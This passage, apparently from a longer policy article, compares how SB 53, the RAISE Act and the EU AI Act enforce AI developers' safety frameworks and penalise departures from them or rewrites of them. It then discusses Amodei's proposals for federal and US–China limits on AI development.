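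The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms, whatever their own frameworks contain. Most providers show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to write a framework and send it to the European AI Office. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way.

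| Law | If a developer departs from its framework | If it rewrites the framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state attorney general can sue | It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The state attorney general can sue | It must publish the new text and its reasons | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
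| EU AI Act | The European Commission can investigate whether it still controls systemic risk | Under the code, it must send the AI Office the new version and an account of what changed within five working days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to leave a promise in its framework but not follow it. If the attorney general sued, a court would have to decide what an ambiguous framework required. OpenAI's critics could not seek such a ruling themselves in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because private parties cannot sue under the law.

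But California enforces whatever the framework contains at the time. A developer that finds a promise inconvenient can delete it, publish its reasons within 30 days and comply fully with what remains. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons in February, so its rewrite would have met that requirement had the law applied to the policy. The law makes promises easy to withdraw but punishes developers for breaking them, which, if anything, gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in the first place.

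A developer would find it harder to escape European law by rewriting its safety framework, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the law itself. The code also expects each framework to be at least as good as current best practice. A developer that removed an important safeguard could face action from the Commission even if it fully followed its new framework. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal, which a large developer would probably fear more than a fine.

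The size of the fines matters when a developer has a lot to gain by cheating. In the two-developer example, B stopped wanting to cheat once the chance of being caught exceeded 40%. Adding a fine of *F* billion dollars lowers that threshold to 2/(5 + *F*). California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which is too small to deter a company that expects to gain billions, so the threshold stays at about 40%. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, which lowers the threshold to 31%. Fines for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit can hurt a company's reputation more than its finances.

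Regulators have had little time to show, through enforcement, how they will treat a rewritten framework. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, and New York cannot act before January.

None of the three laws limits the pace of development. Amodei's outline for federal legislation would, and it would also require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the outline voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, rivals can see what Anthropic is doing, but Anthropic has not committed to continuing.

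### Limits between countries

A federal law would bind every developer in the United States but none in China. Because of this, Amodei wrote, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers allows, and rivals should read that condition as a term of his offer. If the lead were six months, a slowdown that set them back by more than six months would let unrestrained projects overtake them. A joint limit agreed on American terms therefore has an implied escape clause, which depends on an estimate of China's progress that the parties could dispute.

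Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

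The order makes sense given how much trust each agreement would require. A government loses little by giving up biological weapons made with AI, even if the other side cheats. If it accepts a speed limit on AI development and the other side cheats, it could lose its lead. A speed limit is also harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a training run is software on computers that also do other work.

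The two governments have started much lower on the scale. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's proposed AI compact would go to the G20, which has the advantage of including both the United States and China. G20 members could bind the companies in their territory by law, which the companies cannot do to one another. Each member would still have to persuade the others that it would enforce those laws when its own national champion was leading in AI.
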